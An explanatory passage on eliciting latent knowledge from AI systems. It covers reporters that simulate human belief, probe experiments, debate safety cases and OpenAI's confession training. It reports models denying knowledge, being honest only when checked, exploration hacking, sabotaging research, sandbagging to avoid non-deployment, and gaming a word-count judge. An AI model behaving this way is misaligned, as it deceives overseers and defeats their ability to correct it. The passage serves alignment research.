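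The user who couldn't see suppressed error messages had a similar problem, but here people try to solve it by asking the system. The predictor could hardly predict this video correctly without working out that somebody would put up a screen. Developers therefore add a reporter, a component that can use the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations where people know the answer and hope it will also answer correctly where they don't.

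Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose people label 10,000 situations, all simple enough for them to get right. In each one, a person would believe the truth, so both reporters give 10,000 right answers and earn the same reward. They differ only in cases like the screen, where the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people instead mislabel 50 of the 10,000 situations, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistakes and matches every label, while the translator matches 9,950.

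### Better evaluators

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can think of one plausible kind of model that would defeat it, because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become. Their counterexamples show that a method can fail, but they don't show that it usually would.

One proposal is to collect labels for cases that fool most people. A trusted person operates the vault, secretly tampers with the camera and labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gets the case wrong, but a reporter that simulates somebody who checks all 100 gets every such case right. The second reporter still misses an attack based on physics that no person understands.

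AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, perhaps with the help of debate or iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if these methods work, training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training one that can also explain it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might need much less computation than one that can also explain to a biologist why they fold that way. The predictor could then use information that even the best-assisted person lacks, and a reporter that simulates that person would leave it out. If this is right, even a perfect debate would fail to reveal some of the information a system uses.

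In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the paper, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, several entrants suggested training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than the last one. Developers could label each answer with the evaluator who judged it, so that the reporter learns how evaluators differ. But nobody knows what it would do when asked to satisfy an evaluator unlike any in its training data.

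*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels in a small experiment. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, correcting it earned 1 point and agreeing earned *s* points, where *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers prompted the model with a description it had never seen, of an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. It wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

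The average combines six training runs that worked well with three that failed. The test was also much easier than the vault. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user already earned more than agreeing, so the model only had to continue a pattern from its training. In the vault, no evaluator in the training data could have noticed the theft. Harris and colleagues also trained a model on politically biased articles, with and without labels. The labels raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model, without this training, scored 82.0%.

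### Making the simulator more expensive

If both reporters match the labels, developers could penalise some feature that only the simulator is likely to have. A penalty on complexity may favour the translator when the predictor is simple, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more sophisticated, and if the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, the penalty favours the simulator. Suppose the simulator takes 100 million parameters. The translator might take 10 million if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, and 500 million if it represents the world as physical fields, in which even a diamond has no short description.

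A penalty on computation looks more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to compute the person's view separately. This advantage disappears if people's reasoning about the training cases is easy to reproduce. Christiano and colleagues think developers might solve this by including cases where that reasoning is hard to reproduce, but they don't settle whether it would work.

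Developers could also penalise a reporter for answering late. The predictor computes that a thief takes the diamond before it computes whether a later clue, such as a tear in the screen, will reveal the theft. The translator can answer after the first result, while the simulator has to wait for the second. However, a careful thief might first make the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and steal the real one only if nobody could notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the thief will steal anything. A reporter that answers as soon as either result is available can say "the diamond is safe" before an honest reporter can answer.

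Other proposals test the reporter's answers for consistency. People might compare two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, and become suspicious if the reporter mentions only the obvious case. Entrants in the contest suggested a version in which a thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A translator gives almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

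A dishonest reporter could keep its answers consistent in every way that people can test. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They add that their argument is far from conclusive, since inventing a story that fits many unknown situations might take more computation than answering honestly. The screen test, which penalises large changes in the answer when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly, has a further problem. Some predictors might store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

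Training several reporters and requiring them to agree doesn't help unless some of them are translators. Rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI system also fails, because the reporter can pass on information through its choice of words or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check.

The main reply to all these counterexamples is that they may never occur, because the easiest way for a reporter to answer may be to use what the predictor has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but don't want to depend on it. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%.

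### What later experiments found

Experiments on this question mostly use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 small models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. In one task, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt named Bob. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

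They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method closed 75% of this gap, so it scored about 0.79. Even when the models' answers were wrong, their internal activity contained much of the truth, and a probe could find it without any examples of the models being wrong.

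This supports the hope that translation is the natural outcome. But the researchers created the errors themselves and used a name in the prompt to switch them on. The researchers who studied misled evaluators found that planted errors can be much easier to detect than those that arise in ordinary training. Methods that trained the probe without labels did much worse. One such method, which looks for a feature with opposite values for a statement and its negation, recovered only 15% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions together.

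*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) made the tests more realistic. In one, a model saw a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the methods became less accurate when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In another, the prompt asked whether public statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. These failures resemble the human simulator. A model represents many things besides the truth, including what somebody believes, and a method that looks for the most prominent feature may find one of those instead.

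Real data can cause other problems. Almost all the programs that a developer wants to check for malicious code may be harmless, and some questions have no definite answer. None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested worked reliably under these conditions. Combining several probes, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for choosing true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and help to predict one another. Canavan and colleagues report that, for small datasets, training on such labels worked as well as training on correct ones. But in a test in the 2025 paper where the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. The method can find a concept that the model already associates with the question, but that concept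 may not be the one people want.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that denied what they knew. They trained one to reply as if the user were a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. Another AI system tried to discover the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. A denial in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, although a person who suspects a secret may still be able to extract it.

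### Honest only when somebody is checking

A system that answers honestly in every training case might still be honest only when people will check its answers, if it can tell when that is. During training it would earn the same reward as a system that is always honest, so the reward would not favor either one.

A system could also prevent training from changing it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the answers a system gives, so a system that never tries a high-reward answer won't learn to give it. Avoiding such answers in order to stay unchanged is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might hold back a good objection that would teach people to catch the debater's own falsehoods. If it raises the objection once in a million debates, a training run of 100,000 debates has only about a 10% chance of including it.

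### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what developers would need besides debate to rule out such behaviour. A safety case sets out, claim by claim and with evidence for each, why people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument for safety makes four claims:

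1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. When both debaters play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the company uses the system.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The theory of debate supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous process that follows every argument and counterargument and has people judge where each one ends. Debate should reach the same conclusion by following a single line of argument. This requires rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind.

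They also need good human input, meaning that people reliably reward the right answer on the final points that reach them. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest testing people on questions with known answers, but success there might not carry over to other questions. They also concede that some truths may come only from experience with many examples, and that no chain of arguments could establish them. A simulator of the best-assisted person would miss such truths.

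The first claim requires exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters haven't avoided strategies that would earn them much more reward. Nobody knows how to get such guarantees. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the opponent soon starts winning more often, it had probably been holding back good arguments. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward the best of them would earn.

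To support the third claim, developers would keep training the system while they use it. A debate would evaluate every action, and the developers would update the system after every *k* actions. If the debate catches the bad actions, a system that behaved worse in use than in training would earn less reward, which removes much of the benefit of being honest only during training.

Continued training can correct a mistake only after it has happened, so the fourth claim limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where no single answer can do much damage. If ρ is the most damage that one decision can do, roughly ρ*k* of damage is possible before the next update. With ρ at 2 and *k* at 50, that is 100, which may be acceptable when the total at stake is a million. If a single decision could destroy the whole million, a later update would not help.

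In the research example, suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and effective sabotage takes ten bad actions. The system would average one bad action per run, and if errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in a run would be about one in nine million. But a system that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 100 bad actions in the hundredth has the same average error rate. The safety case therefore depends on frequent updates within each run. Resetting the data centre should also keep the system from spreading a plan over several runs.

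Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. The debate experiments of 2026 haven't filled its main gaps, since critics learned to object to correct solutions and models learned very little from the attempt to train them in prover-estimator debate.

### Rewarding a confession separately

Another approach, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), has the model answer as usual and then write a report, called a confession. The report covers which instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward it gained by cheating and also earns the reward for honesty.

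OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran tests designed to make it misbehave. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If so, the model failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. According to OpenAI, most of the failures to confess came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

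The judge that scores the confession can be wrong, so the model might learn to deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that admitting a fault is usually easier than hiding it. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance and so earns more reward on average. In the confession afterwards, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how the trick worked. If the judge accepts this admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it. The judge's job is also easier, because it only has to confirm one fault, as with a good critique.

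OpenAI trained a model to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and increasingly fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

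This is direct evidence that the pressure on an answer need not affect the report. But word counts suit the method well, because even a poor judge can count the words in one sentence once the model points it out. In general, honesty earns more reward than lying only if the judge accepts a true admission more often than a false denial. In the vault example, people see a perfect video and might accept "I followed the instructions" 95% of the time. Admitting the theft earns more only if the system can prove it to them more than 95% of the time. Confessions therefore help where the evidence is easy to check once somebody produces it, though they reveal misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

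### What OpenAI reported in 2026

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After the training, the model was much more likely to say that it had failed an objective in cases where it had misbehaved. Before, it had often said in such cases that it was unsure. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

One test showed the opposite. The model was told that the developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to get questions wrong on purpose. After training, fewer of its confessions counted as complete. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. Still, the motive distinguishes deliberate failure from an ordinary mistake, and a developer who reads only that the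 answers were wrong may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

A model's visible reasoning, the text it writes before answering, can reveal motives that a confession leaves out. Barak and colleagues tested how well a second model could detect influences on an answer, such as a hint in the prompt. In many tests, the second model did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some the confession helped. Barak and colleagues point out that the tests weren't well suited to confessions, because following a hint isn't necessarily wrong.

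A model's visible reasoning may be informative because developers don't reward it directly, so the model writes whatever helps it with the task. But future training methods or designs could make that reasoning harder to read. Confessions still worked when the model answered without any visible reasoning. But they have a fixed structure, so a model might honestly answer every question in a confession without mentioning a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to ask about.
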